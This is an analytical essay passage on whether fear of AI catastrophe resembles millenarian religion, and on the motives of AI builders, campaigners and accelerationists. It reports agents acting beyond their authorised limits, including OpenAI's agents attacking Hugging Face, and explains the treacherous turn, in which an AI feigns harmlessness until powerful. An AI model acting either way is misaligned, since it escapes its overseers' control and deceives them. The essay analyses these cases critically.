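Researchers have tested cognitive dissonance in thousands of experiments since the events in Oak Park, according to QOSHE's column, so the evidence for the theory doesn't depend on that case. In one common design, students write an essay in favour of something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. The researchers remind some students that they are free to refuse and tell the others to write. Students who were reminded can't blame the researcher for what they wrote, as the others can, so they should feel more dissonance and may reduce it by deciding that higher fees aren't so bad.

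Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues ran this experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories across 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). Students who were free to refuse did not change their attitudes significantly more than those who weren't. But students who argued against their own view ended up less opposed to the policy than students who wrote about something neutral. Dissonance could explain that, but so could having just spent time thinking of arguments for the other side. The team based its design on a 1983 study that had only ten people in each condition and reported an implausibly large effect.

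The Harmon-Joneses object that even the students meant to have little choice felt fairly free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, accept that this is a reason for caution. But they found nine earlier studies in which researchers claimed support for the theory although the low-choice group had felt even freer. They also list about a hundred earlier experiments, none of which had a plan registered in advance. They say their results show that one of the theory's main experimental methods isn't reliable, but neither prove nor disprove the theory itself.

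Writing a short essay about fees is very different from losing a job over a flood. A 1975 experiment by Daniel Batson, which the Harmon-Joneses also cite, is closer to a failed prophecy. Christians read an article indicating that Jesus was not the son of God, and those who believed the article became more convinced of his divinity. The participants decided for themselves whether to believe the article, so those who did may already have differed from the others. Still, the result suggests that evidence against a treasured belief can strengthen it, at least for a while.

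### What people keep

A date seems to be the easiest part of an apocalyptic belief to give up. Martin stopped mentioning hers, the Witnesses recalculated theirs, and some Millerites decided that the event had happened in heaven. Broader beliefs last much longer, and keeping them isn't always irrational. When no flood came on 21 December, that proved Martin's prophecy false, but it was only weak evidence against the existence of flying saucers.

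Sacrifice may help explain who stays. The Laugheads had lost a job and a good reputation, and they kept looking for messages from space, while people with less at stake left after the first pickups failed to happen. Cognitive dissonance theory predicts this pattern. But people who sacrifice more probably already believe more strongly, and nobody has separated the two explanations in these groups. Nobody measured how much purpose members got from their beliefs before the predicted date and then followed all of them, including those who left.

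Martin's later life suggests that a role can outlast the prediction that created it. As Sister Thedra, she had new followers who knew almost nothing about the flood, and she still claimed to speak for higher beings. If a need for purpose works like this, people will protect whichever belief their role depends on, and Ines will protect the belief that her audits work.

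## How far does AI risk resemble a millenarian movement?

People who think AI doom is a religion often compare its believers with groups like Dorothy Martin's. A millenarian movement is a group that expects an imminent, total transformation of the world, usually followed by a perfected order. The name comes from Christ's thousand-year reign in the Book of Revelation. Scholars now use it for groups in many religions and for some secular ones.

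### What makes a movement millenarian

The best-known definition of a millenarian movement comes from the historian Norman Cohn, who studied revolutionary Christian sects of the Middle Ages. The encyclopedia article *New Religious Movements* quotes his five features. Members of a millenarian movement expect a salvation that is collective (the faithful share it), earthly, imminent, total (life becomes perfect, not just better) and miraculous (supernatural agents bring it about).

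Later scholars loosened two of the five criteria. They stopped requiring salvation to be earthly, since the members of Heaven's Gate, who killed themselves in 1997, expected to leave Earth on a spaceship. They also replaced "supernatural" with "superhuman", because UFO believers think of their rescuers as physical beings who obey natural laws. The Critical Dictionary of Apocalyptic and Millenarian Movements also includes secular movements, and notes that scholars have long compared Nazism and communism with millenarian groups.

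Cohn's definition would have excluded a superintelligence because it is only a machine, but the newer one includes it. This makes the resemblance less significant, because any forecast about machines that outdo people now meets that part of the definition. Salvation is central to both definitions, so someone who expects AI to kill everyone, with nothing good to follow, is not a millenarian under either.

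AI risk more closely resembles what the folklorist Daniel Wojcik calls avertive apocalypticism, the belief that a catastrophe is near but that people can prevent it. Most of the examples in *Avertive Apocalypticism* (Wojcik, 2011) are religious. Members of the Aetherius Society, a UFO group, store their prayers in "Spiritual Energy Batteries" and release them when disaster threatens. They credit these prayers with ending the Cold War and stopping an earthquake that would have sunk California. But Wojcik also includes secular warnings, such as Jonathan Schell's book on nuclear war, Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* and Paul Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb*.

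*Why Study Millennialism Today?* separates the belief that people can prevent a coming disaster from avertive millennialism, which adds that salvation for an elect will follow once they have prevented it. Effective altruists who count 100 trillion potential descendants come fairly close to avertive millennialism, although the magnificent future they imagine is for everyone. Other people who fear an AI catastrophe may have no such future in mind and simply not want their friends to die.

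Avertive beliefs give their holders much more to do than fatalistic ones. Many evangelical Christians think that the end will follow God's fixed timetable, so trying to prevent it is hopeless and perhaps heretical. By contrast, a member of the Aetherius Society thinks her prayers might save California. If people adopt apocalyptic beliefs because they want a heroic role, avertive groups should attract more people who want such a role than fatalistic groups do. Researchers could test this by comparing how strongly new recruits to each kind of group want to matter.

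### The scholars who apply it to AI

In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) found three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism in popular science books on robotics and AI: alienation from the world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of human beings to live there in purified bodies. His examples include Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who look forward to a paradise of intelligent machines. The study is therefore good evidence of religious themes among people who welcome AI, but it provides much less evidence about people who fear it.

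The anthropologist Beth Singler joined about sixty people, mostly students, at a two-day conference in Britain where they discussed using technology to end suffering and death. When she suggested that their search for an ultimate ethical truth sounded like talk of a god, they strongly denied it. She also read discussions on LessWrong without taking part. In a 2016 survey of the forum, 84% of respondents held no religious views, but only about 30% came from families without a religion.

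Singler's work on LessWrong focused on Roko's Basilisk, a 2010 thought experiment in which a future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and didn't help to create it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it, saying the post had psychologically harmed some readers. Other users compared it with the hell they had heard about in Sunday school. The resemblance to hell is obvious, but this is one strange episode, and the usual argument for AI doom involves no punishment. Singler also found hope and despair mostly in different places, whereas a millenarian group typically offers both.

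Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed academic work on the extinction narrative. In September 2024, they searched two databases of scholarly journals, found 188 publications and selected 81 peer-reviewed papers, with at least two of the three researchers reading each one. In these papers, they found bold predictions, questionable calculations and "at times, quasi-messianic" conviction that AI will surpass humanity. Many of the papers assume that machines will become conscious, and almost none discuss practical limits such as chips, money or politics.

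These are serious criticisms of the papers, but not all of them apply to the case for AI doom. A machine wouldn't need to be conscious to be dangerous. Bareis and colleagues also don't count how many of the 81 papers show messianic confidence. As they acknowledge, their method misses views published elsewhere, and much of the debate takes place in books and blogs.

### The features compared

The table sets out how well the comparison works for people who fear AI catastrophe, leaving aside those who expect AI to bring paradise.

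| Feature | Millenarian movements | People who fear AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Imminence | The end is near | Many expect it within decades, some within years |
| Total scale | The whole world changes | Everyone dies or permanently loses control |
| An elect with special knowledge | The faithful know the truth, and often only they will be saved | Some think they understand what others miss, but they would die too |
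| A promised paradise | Usually follows the catastrophe | Never follows the catastrophe, though some expect a great future without it |
| A supernatural cause | God, angels or, in newer groups, aliens | A machine that people build |
| Dated predictions | Some groups name a day | Usually a range of years or a probability, often no date |
| Response to failure | Members recalculate, reinterpret or leave | Some forecasters publish their errors, others make claims that can't fail yet |
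| Openness to outsiders' evidence | Low where revelation settles the matter | Mixed |

AI risk most resembles a millenarian movement in the imminence and scale of the predicted catastrophe. Any real threat of near-term extinction would share these features, so one cannot use them to tell a sect from a sound warning.

The idea of an elect applies only in part. The 144,000 people whom Laughead expected to be saved would have been both safe and important. AI-risk culture offers only importance, because understanding the danger doesn't protect anyone from it. Wishful thinking about survival is therefore a poor explanation for belief in AI catastrophe, but a desire for purpose could still explain it, because feeling important is enough to satisfy that desire.

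*The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot, 2026) finds a much closer match. It describes six stages of a millenarian story: a corrupt world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to humanity's survival, an intervention that saves it, and a utopia. In the AI version, our bodies are imperfect, technology promises to free us from them, people lose their jobs, a superintelligence threatens everyone, a brilliant researcher makes it safe, and abundance follows.

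But these stages come from different people. The complaint about bodies and the digital utopia come mainly from enthusiasts like Kurzweil, while the threat to survival comes from people like Yudkowsky. Thelot also says that in both stories the cataclysm is inevitable and necessary for paradise. That describes the tradition in which, as *The paradox of secular apocalyptic thought* puts it, crisis is "the vehicle to wipe away corruption", but not people who campaign to halt AI development to avoid the cataclysm altogether.

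The comparison fits parts of the AI-risk community better than it fits the belief itself. The Critical Dictionary lists common features of millenarian movements, drawn from the biblical scholar Dale Allison, including charismatic leaders, intense loyalty and treating fellow members as family. The Leverage researchers, who lived together and dated within the group, had at least some of these features. Most AI researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10% don't belong to such a group, so showing that some rationalist houses were like sects explains very little about why those researchers gave that answer.

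### Dates that passed

Yudkowsky has made predictions that failed. Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous online archive, quotes his guess in 2001 that an AI designed to improve itself would take off "between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". It also lists a 1996 prediction of his that pointed to 2021. In 1993 the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge said that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. All three forecasts failed, but an archive of mistakes can't be used to estimate how often such forecasts fail.

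When Yudkowsky gave his 2001 date, he expected his own team to build the AI, and he was looking forward to it. He later changed his institute's purpose from building such a system to warning about it and, according to the archive, publicly cited such predictions as an error. He changed his mind before the whole range of dates had passed, and by 2008 he had published a chapter on AI as a global danger. Unlike William Miller's followers, who kept the promise by saying the event had happened in heaven, Yudkowsky gave it up.

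Still, his change of mind left him with an equally important role. He had planned to create the machine that would transform the world, and now he was trying to stop such a machine from destroying it. This fits the idea that people give up the predicted date but hold on to the belief their role depends on, as Martin did. It also fits a simpler explanation, that he noticed a terrible flaw in his plan and started working on it.

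Researchers who checked a collection of AI predictions found no evidence that technological prophets predict the great event just early enough to live to see it, as some suspect. Such timing would make sense if they hoped to escape death. The researchers did find that forecasters tend to put human-level AI about 15 to 25 years away, whenever they are writing. This is a reason to doubt the forecasts, but it doesn't suggest that the forecasters fear death.

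The best recent record comes from *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over AI research and, in one of two endings, kills everyone. In February 2026, Kokotajlo and his co-authors graded their early predictions and concluded that progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario said. They later changed this to "more like 75%". Something the scenario expected to take two years would take about 37 months at the first rate and 32 at the second.

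The authors have also revised their timelines publicly, sometimes to later dates and sometimes to earlier ones. A group that only ever postponed its date, each time it arrived, would look much more like Martin's group or the Witnesses. The authors were grading their own work, so they may have been generous. More importantly, they could grade only predictions that had already come due, which were mostly about how fast AI would improve. Being right about that would not make them right about whether the resulting machines would kill anyone.

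### Claims that can't fail yet

The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a conditional claim with no date. Our survival so far doesn't refute it, because nobody has built a superintelligence. Surviving the decade wouldn't refute the claim that AI "could" kill everyone by the end of it, either. Survival also can't refute a p(doom) of 10% without a deadline, and even with a deadline, survival would be the more likely outcome. One paper in Bareis and colleagues' review does give a deadline for humanity's permanent disempowerment, but not until 2100.

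Bareis and colleagues say that such futures can be neither proven nor disproven, only judged as more or less plausible. That is a good reason to distrust anyone who is certain about them, but not to ignore them. Engineers also can't prove in advance that a bridge will fall in an earthquake, but they can test its steel. People can likewise test the premises of the argument for AI doom, such as whether training reliably controls what a system will do in a new situation.

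If the catastrophe never comes, people who worked to prevent it may say they succeeded. Wojcik finds this explanation in several groups whose prophecies failed, and Martin's Christmas message was another example. The explanation is sometimes true. Scientists could measure the effect of the clean-up on the ozone layer, though Aetherians have no comparable way to measure the effect of their prayers.

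Ines is somewhere between the two. Her employer could hide ten dangerous flaws in AI models and see how many her team finds. Finding eight would show that the audits can detect flaws, whereas there is no comparable evidence that the prayer batteries do anything. But it wouldn't show that the audits had prevented extinction, and she would be wrong to take credit for that just because humanity had survived.

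### Agents outside their limits

In 2026 AI laboratories disclosed that, to make progress on tasks, their agents had acted outside their authorised limits on real computer systems. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Believers in catastrophe can fairly cite these incidents as support for one premise of their argument, that developers can't yet reliably control what such systems do.

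The incidents don't establish a risk of extinction. To pose that risk, a system would also have to be better than people at planning in general, resist being switched off, and be able to kill everyone or permanently take control. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did none of this. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, blames negligence. He says OpenAI took a common technology, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many agents into a poorly isolated environment because it wanted to do well on a hacking test. He expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" if the companies continue like this.

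Newport is probably right that better precautions would have prevented the attack. His claim that superintelligence is many key innovations away is weaker. A reader of his essay objected that in September AI systems solved a reasoning benchmark on which they had scored under 2% earlier in the year, though success on a benchmark doesn't show that superintelligence is close. Newport's explanation of the attack is also less reassuring than it sounds, because negligence is one way of losing control, especially if companies in a race tend to be careless.

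How much the incidents should change someone's p(doom) depends on how surprising they would be if no catastrophe were coming. Suppose Ines's estimate was 8% before the incidents, and she thinks there was an 80% chance of such incidents this year if AI is heading for catastrophe and a 40% chance if it isn't. The incidents should raise her estimate to about 15%. If she instead agrees with Newport that careless companies would have had such incidents either way, her estimate should stay at about 8%.

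By the same reasoning, a year without incidents should have lowered her estimate, to about 3% on the first set of numbers. If she would have raised her estimate after an attack but kept it at 8% after a quiet year, she is collecting confirmation rather than treating the incidents as evidence. A believer does the same when he sees every earthquake as a sign of the end but draws no conclusion from a year without one.

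Believers in AI doom have an argument for ignoring an AI's good behaviour, which Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. A dangerous AI might pretend to be harmless until it is powerful enough to act. This could happen, since a clever system might work out that misbehaving early would get it switched off. But if Ines uses this argument to dismiss the quiet years, she should also give the attacks less weight, because she expects a dangerous AI to hide rather than misbehave openly.

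### Is the likeness evidence?

Defenders of the case for AI doom reply that a surface resemblance to religion is not evidence for or against a technical claim. Whether engineers can control a powerful machine depends on the machine, not on the story people tell about it. Thelot argues that because AI doom resembles older prophecies, the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties. But Thelot's six stages also include an approaching asteroid that scientists divert at the last second, and governments would be foolish to ignore a real asteroid because it fitted the pattern.

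Wojcik's secular examples are a problem for Thelot's argument too. Carson and Ehrlich both warned of a disaster that people could still prevent. Carson was largely right about the harm pesticides did to wildlife, but the mass famines Ehrlich predicted did not happen. Their warnings had the same form, so readers in the 1960s couldn't have used the form to decide which one to believe.

A better answer from critics is that the shared structure leads people to make the same errors. Hughes (2008), in *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, argues that millennial thinking, secular as well as religious, makes people misjudge catastrophic risks and respond to them fatalistically or in other unsuitable ways. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies a similar argument to Toby Ord, whose book attributes most of this century's existential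 risk to AI. The essay suggests that implicit religious narratives led him to exaggerate the danger.

This suspicion is reasonable, and a reader who can't judge the technical arguments should trust confident estimates from a close-knit, sect-like group less because of it. But Hughes says the bias can make people underestimate a risk as well as overestimate it. It may influence someone who expects a benevolent superintelligence to bring paradise just as much as someone who expects doom. The resemblance alone therefore doesn't show whether Ord's figure is too high or too low.

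To show that someone's estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is too high, critics would need to find an error in the reasoning behind it or measure the influence of apocalyptic stories. They could compare AI researchers who grew up with such stories with equally expert colleagues who didn't. If the first group gave much higher estimates after reading the same technical evidence, the stories would probably be affecting their judgement. Hughes warned of this possible bias in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom co-edited, so people who study these dangers have known about it since at least 2008.

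## Do the people building AI draw significance from it too?

People who build AI talk about their work at least as grandly as people who fear it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has long described its mission as solving intelligence, then using it to solve everything else. Dario Amodei opens *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay from June 2026, with the hobbits in *The Lord of the Rings* who try to rouse Treebeard, a slow-moving tree creature, before an army cuts down his forest. Treebeard stands for governments, so the hobbits are presumably people like Amodei. If a wish for importance leads people to build AI as well as to fear it, that wish can't by itself explain why anyone expects AI to kill us.

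### What OpenAI's founders wrote in private

Mission statements are partly advertising, so private messages are better evidence of what builders want. Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI, which the two men founded with others, made many such messages public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects them.

In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he thought almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Where it wasn't obvious how to do that, Altman, Musk, Bill Gates and two other technology billionaires would decide, which would give the five of them a role that few jobs could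 match in significance.

On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Musk told its researchers that their rivals outgunned them by a ridiculous margin but that "we have right on our side". In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, wrote that with enough money they had a real chance to set the initial conditions for the birth of human-level AI.

In these messages, Altman was trying to interest a rich donor, and Musk was encouraging new staff. When the two men drafted OpenAI's launch announcement, Musk wrote that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. In the draft, they admitted that the pay was low and hoped that the goal would matter more to the best researchers. So the emails may be better evidence of what the founders expected to appeal to the people they hired than of what they wanted themselves.

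Altman's argument also depends on the claim that AI is "going to happen anyway". If nobody else were going to build dangerous AI, the safest course would be not to build it. A builder who wants to be a hero therefore has a motive to overestimate how inevitable AI is, just as a campaigner has a motive to overestimate how much campaigning helps. Salon (2024) asks why people who fear extinction, including Musk, Altman and Amodei, went on to found AI companies. Altman's answer, which he gave before OpenAI existed, was that AI is inevitable, and this may be correct, but it also gives him more to do than any other answer would.

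### Money, rivalry and curiosity

Some of OpenAI's first researchers gave up a lot of money to join. Wojciech Zaremba had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, while OpenAI initially offered its founding team $175,000 each. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make the whole team huge counteroffers. He told Musk he thought the mission motivated everyone, but he wanted to raise their pay anyway. The next day OpenAI gave them each another $100,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other offers.

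Money later became a more open motive. Fortune (2026) reports that in September 2017 Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, wrote in his journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He said in a deposition that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation but "definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman’s deposition* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) reports that by May 2026 he valued his stake at almost $30 billion. Nobody could have counted on such a fortune in 2015, so it doesn't explain why he helped found a non-profit, but it would be a good reason to stay.

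Rivalry is harder to separate from fear of catastrophe. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", because it would be really bad news if a company with its "one mind to rule the world philosophy" won. Someone who believed this would have to beat DeepMind to protect humanity, but a person who simply hated losing would also try to beat it. Musk cared about status too. When Microsoft offered OpenAI cheap computing, he said that not looking like Microsoft's marketing tool was worth far more than $50 million.

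Another motive is curiosity. In his updates to Musk, Sutskever delights in the research and calls it "magical" that programs can keep improving just by competing with one another. Hassabis has often said that he wants AI to help him understand the nature of reality. A curious person might want to build AI even without being recognized for it.

Amodei gives a more personal reason in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He hopes that AI will cure most major diseases within five to ten years.

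Even close colleagues can find it hard to tell which motive is at work. In September 2017, OpenAI's founders were arguing over who should control the organisation. Sutskever called it the "highest stakes conversation" he and Brockman had ever taken part in, in an email published in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*. That day they asked Altman, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?", and how it connected to his political goals, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) If people who had worked with Altman for nearly two years had to ask, outsiders should be cautious about inferring his motives from an interview.

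### The accelerationists' cause

The best-known case for accelerationism, the view that AI should develop as fast as possible, is the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023. He argues that slowing AI down will cost lives, and likens preventing a life-saving AI to murder. He invites his readers to go on a hero's journey and conquer dragons. He lists existential risk among his enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. AI-risk culture offers much the same heroic role, but in Andreessen's version the danger is the people who want to slow AI down.

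In 2022 Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posted as "Beff Jezos", and several pseudonymous collaborators published the founding texts of effective accelerationism. The group argued from thermodynamics that the universe favours systems that capture and use more energy. It concluded that, because intelligent civilisations do this especially well, people should help intelligence grow and spread to the stars, whether or not it remains human. Even if the physics were right, the conclusion wouldn't follow, because a physical tendency doesn't give anyone a duty to further it. But the idea can still be a powerful source of purpose, because it lets people see their work as part of a cause as large as the universe.

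A few people go further and accept that AI may replace us. Google co-founder Larry Page has reportedly called efforts to prevent extinction by AI "speciesist", according to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024). The magazine also quotes Richard Sutton, a pioneer of training AI systems with rewards, as saying that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". Sutton thinks an event that most people would call a catastrophe is possible, and he finds meaning in letting it happen.

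Money is an obvious rival explanation for Andreessen, whose firm invests in technology companies. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that venture capitalists present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty, which makes them look like guardians of humanity's future instead of financiers. Nobody can check their promises now because the future they describe is so distant and vague. But money doesn't explain why someone with no shares in an AI company would spend his free time defending accelerationism online. He may enjoy feeling that he is on the side of the universe, or he may simply find the arguments convincing.

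### Does heroism cause the race?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, thinks that heroic responsibility is partly to blame for the race between AI laboratories. Several companies are trying to build superintelligence without humanity's consent, and each thinks, or at least says, that this is justified because it is trying to save the world. Dai considers this attitude dangerous in people who can't overcome their own biases, which is nearly everyone, though he doesn't claim that the companies all learned it from Yudkowsky. Boards, courts and the need for consent normally limit the harm a mistaken person can do, but a hero who must succeed no matter what has a reason to ignore them. Dai's example is Altman, who would have felt obliged to fight OpenAI's board when it fired him in 2023 if he believed that it was endangering his mission.

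The risk that someone acts on a mistake depends on the number of would-be heroes as well as their judgement. Suppose that founding another AI laboratory would make catastrophe more likely, and that ten people independently consider founding one. If each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a new laboratory would help, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them goes ahead. If a wish to be the hero raises each person's chance of error to 20%, the chance that at least one goes ahead rises to 89%.

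Defenders of heroic responsibility reply that the heads of AI companies are motivated by a desire for power instead. On their view, a responsible person turns down power and money for ethical reasons, and keeps working on a problem after it goes out of fashion. They add that Yudkowsky told his readers to follow ethical rules however high the stakes. Dai doubts that the distinction helps much if power corrupts most people. He also points out that Yudkowsky first planned to build an AI that would take over the world and make it safe.

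A more damaging objection to Dai's argument is that money and rivalry could have caused a race even if nobody had wanted to be a hero. Google bought DeepMind before OpenAI existed, and a technology this profitable would surely have attracted other companies. But the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic gave safety as a reason to start a new laboratory, so the wish to save the world probably brought in at least two strong competitors earlier than money would have.

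Amodei answers this kind of criticism in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026. He argues that the risk from AI depends on how people build it and isn't a fixed chance of disaster, like a roll of the dice, so a careful company can reduce the risk from everyone's AI by setting an example. He asks new recruits who chose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few people do.

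Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as better safety. Amodei's reply works only if the encouragement towards safety outweighs the encouragement to race towards superintelligence, and recruiting stories can't establish that.

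### Do warnings of doom help the companies?

The science writer Adam Becker argues that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy humanity "serve the same interests" as people who think it will solve all our problems. Both predictions make AI seem powerful and inevitable, and so worth investing in. Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes Becker alongside a similar argument by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, who say that some signatories of public warnings are really advertising how powerful their products are. The article's best example is a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon's Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways, which Amazon evidently didn't think would put customers off.

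In *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, a favourable review of Becker's book, Farrell (2025) explains that hope and alarm work together because a laboratory can claim both to be bringing about a wonderful future and to be preventing a terrible one. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* goes further and calls the prophecy of superintelligence "a strategy for power".

But a prediction can help a company even if nobody made it for that reason, and it can also be true. Farrell himself thinks that the great majority of people in this community are not unusually hypocritical, and that ordinary engineers face less temptation than a founder who needs investors. Warnings also don't all serve the same interests. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which would ruin the companies' plans. Becker could reply that their book still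 makes the technology sound impressive. One could test for that effect by checking whether investment or regulation increases more after prominent warnings, but the result would not show why Yudkowsky and Soares believe what they wrote.

### Builders who ask for brakes

In July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist and Zaremba, who had turned down Facebook's offer a decade earlier. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible. This is less than the call for a slowdown that Gold (2026) describes in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

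They didn't agree on whether anyone should use those tools. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he would rather have a plan than a panic. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

If builders get their sense of importance from building, they should resist anything that might slow it down, and the most senior should resist the most. The signatures don't fit this well. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, notes that far more of the biggest names signed than of the staff in general, though he thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. He also relays a count by Andrew Trask, who took staff numbers from LinkedIn:

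| Company | Signatures | Staff | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Anthropic may have the highest share because it attracts people who already worry about AI, or because employees find it easier to sign a letter that their chief executive has signed. Signing also required little sacrifice, since an engineer could feel that she had helped to save the world and still go on making the next model more capable.

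Amodei asked for more in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposes that companies improve their models more slowly but not stop training them. First, each company would give independent evaluators the same access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek an agreement that included authoritarian states.

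He says he changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because studying the weak models of that time to learn about dangerous ones was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology.

A need for significance doesn't easily explain this change. Amodei presumably wanted to matter just as much in 2023, and his personal reason for working on AI is an argument against delay, since patients like his father will die waiting for a cure. But the evidence had changed, and so had his company's position. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express reports that Anthropic was preparing for a stock-market listing that commentators expected to value it at over $2 trillion. The article cites the economist George Stigler, who argued that industries usually obtain regulation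 for their own benefit. A leading company might well like rules that stop others from catching up. President Trump took the opposite view, and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

Calling for delay can also make a person important. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and SpaceX's AI business endorsed Amodei's essay within two days, and he kept his company, unlike Jacob Coxon, who resigned before his equity vested. A wish to matter could lead a builder either to resist a slowdown or to lead one, so Amodei's essay is poor evidence for or against that motive. Better evidence would be a builder who supported a plan that left him with nothing important to do, such as closing his laboratory and handing its research to an international body. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but for now he considers a pause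 infeasible and undesirable.

### A role on every side

People can feel important by building AI, opposing it or hurrying it along, but each role depends on different beliefs:

| Role | Beliefs that make it important | Beliefs that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Careful builder | AI is coming anyway, and the danger depends on who builds it | Nobody can make it safe, or nobody else would build it |
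| Campaigner against AI | The danger is serious, and people can still stop it | The danger is tiny, or nothing can stop it |
| Accelerationist | AI will do enormous good, and its opponents are delaying it | It will probably kill everyone, or nobody can affect its speed |

Suppose that 60% of the people in each of these roles have a strong need to matter, compared with 30% of dentists. Learning that a stranger has this need would then double the odds that she works on AI rather than as a dentist. We would learn nothing about whether she builds AI or campaigns against it, or about her p(doom). On these numbers, the motive explains why people are drawn to AI but not why some of them expect catastrophe.

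These percentages are invented, and the real ones might differ between the roles. If 80% of campaigners had a strong need to matter and only 40% of builders did, the purpose hypothesis would have some explanatory power after all. The statements of Altman, Musk, Amodei and Andreessen give no reason to expect that gap, but famous founders aren't typical of the engineers who work for them.

People can choose among several heroic roles, but once they have chosen one, they can still fall into motivated reasoning. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small. Mowshowitz remarks that Amodei has to believe this, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. A campaigner has a similar reason to believe that campaigning works, and an accelerationist has a reason to think that the danger is exaggerated.

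If Ines's friend had taken her to an AI company's recruiting evening instead of a meeting about AI risk, she might have joined the company with the same p(doom) of 10%. In her fourth year there, she might have seen evidence that by her own standards should have raised her estimate to 20%, and found a reason to disregard it. Her wish for purpose would have kept her from raising her estimate, just as it kept her from lowering it as an auditor.

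## Can a sense of purpose follow from fear instead of causing it?

In every version of Ines's story so far, she wants a purpose before she finds a cause. The rival explanation is that fear comes first. Someone content with his life concludes that a danger is real and only later finds meaning in working against it, so his sense of purpose can't explain why he came to believe in the danger. Psychologists have studied how people find meaning under threat, including people caring for dying partners and, more recently, young people worried about climate change.

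### Three ways of coping

In 1984, the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Susan Folkman defined coping as what people think and do to try to manage the demands on them, whether or not they succeed. Problem-focused coping means trying to solve the problem, or at least finding out what one can do about it. Emotion-focused coping means trying to get rid of the bad feelings, for example by avoiding the subject or denying that it matters.

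Some people face a problem they can neither solve nor ignore. A man whose wife is dying can't cure her, but he still has to look after her every day. *Positive psychological states and coping with severe stress* (Folkman, 1997) described how people in intense distress can have positive feelings too. *The case for positive emotions in the stress process* (Folkman, 2008) reviewed evidence on the kinds of coping that produce those feelings. One is meaning-focused coping, in which people manage distress about a problem by drawing on values, trust and purpose, without denying the problem. The husband might stop hoping for a cure and aim to make his wife's last months comfortable, or he might treasure an ordinary breakfast with her. Folkman also counts reordering priorities and finding some benefit in a bad situation as meaning-focused coping.

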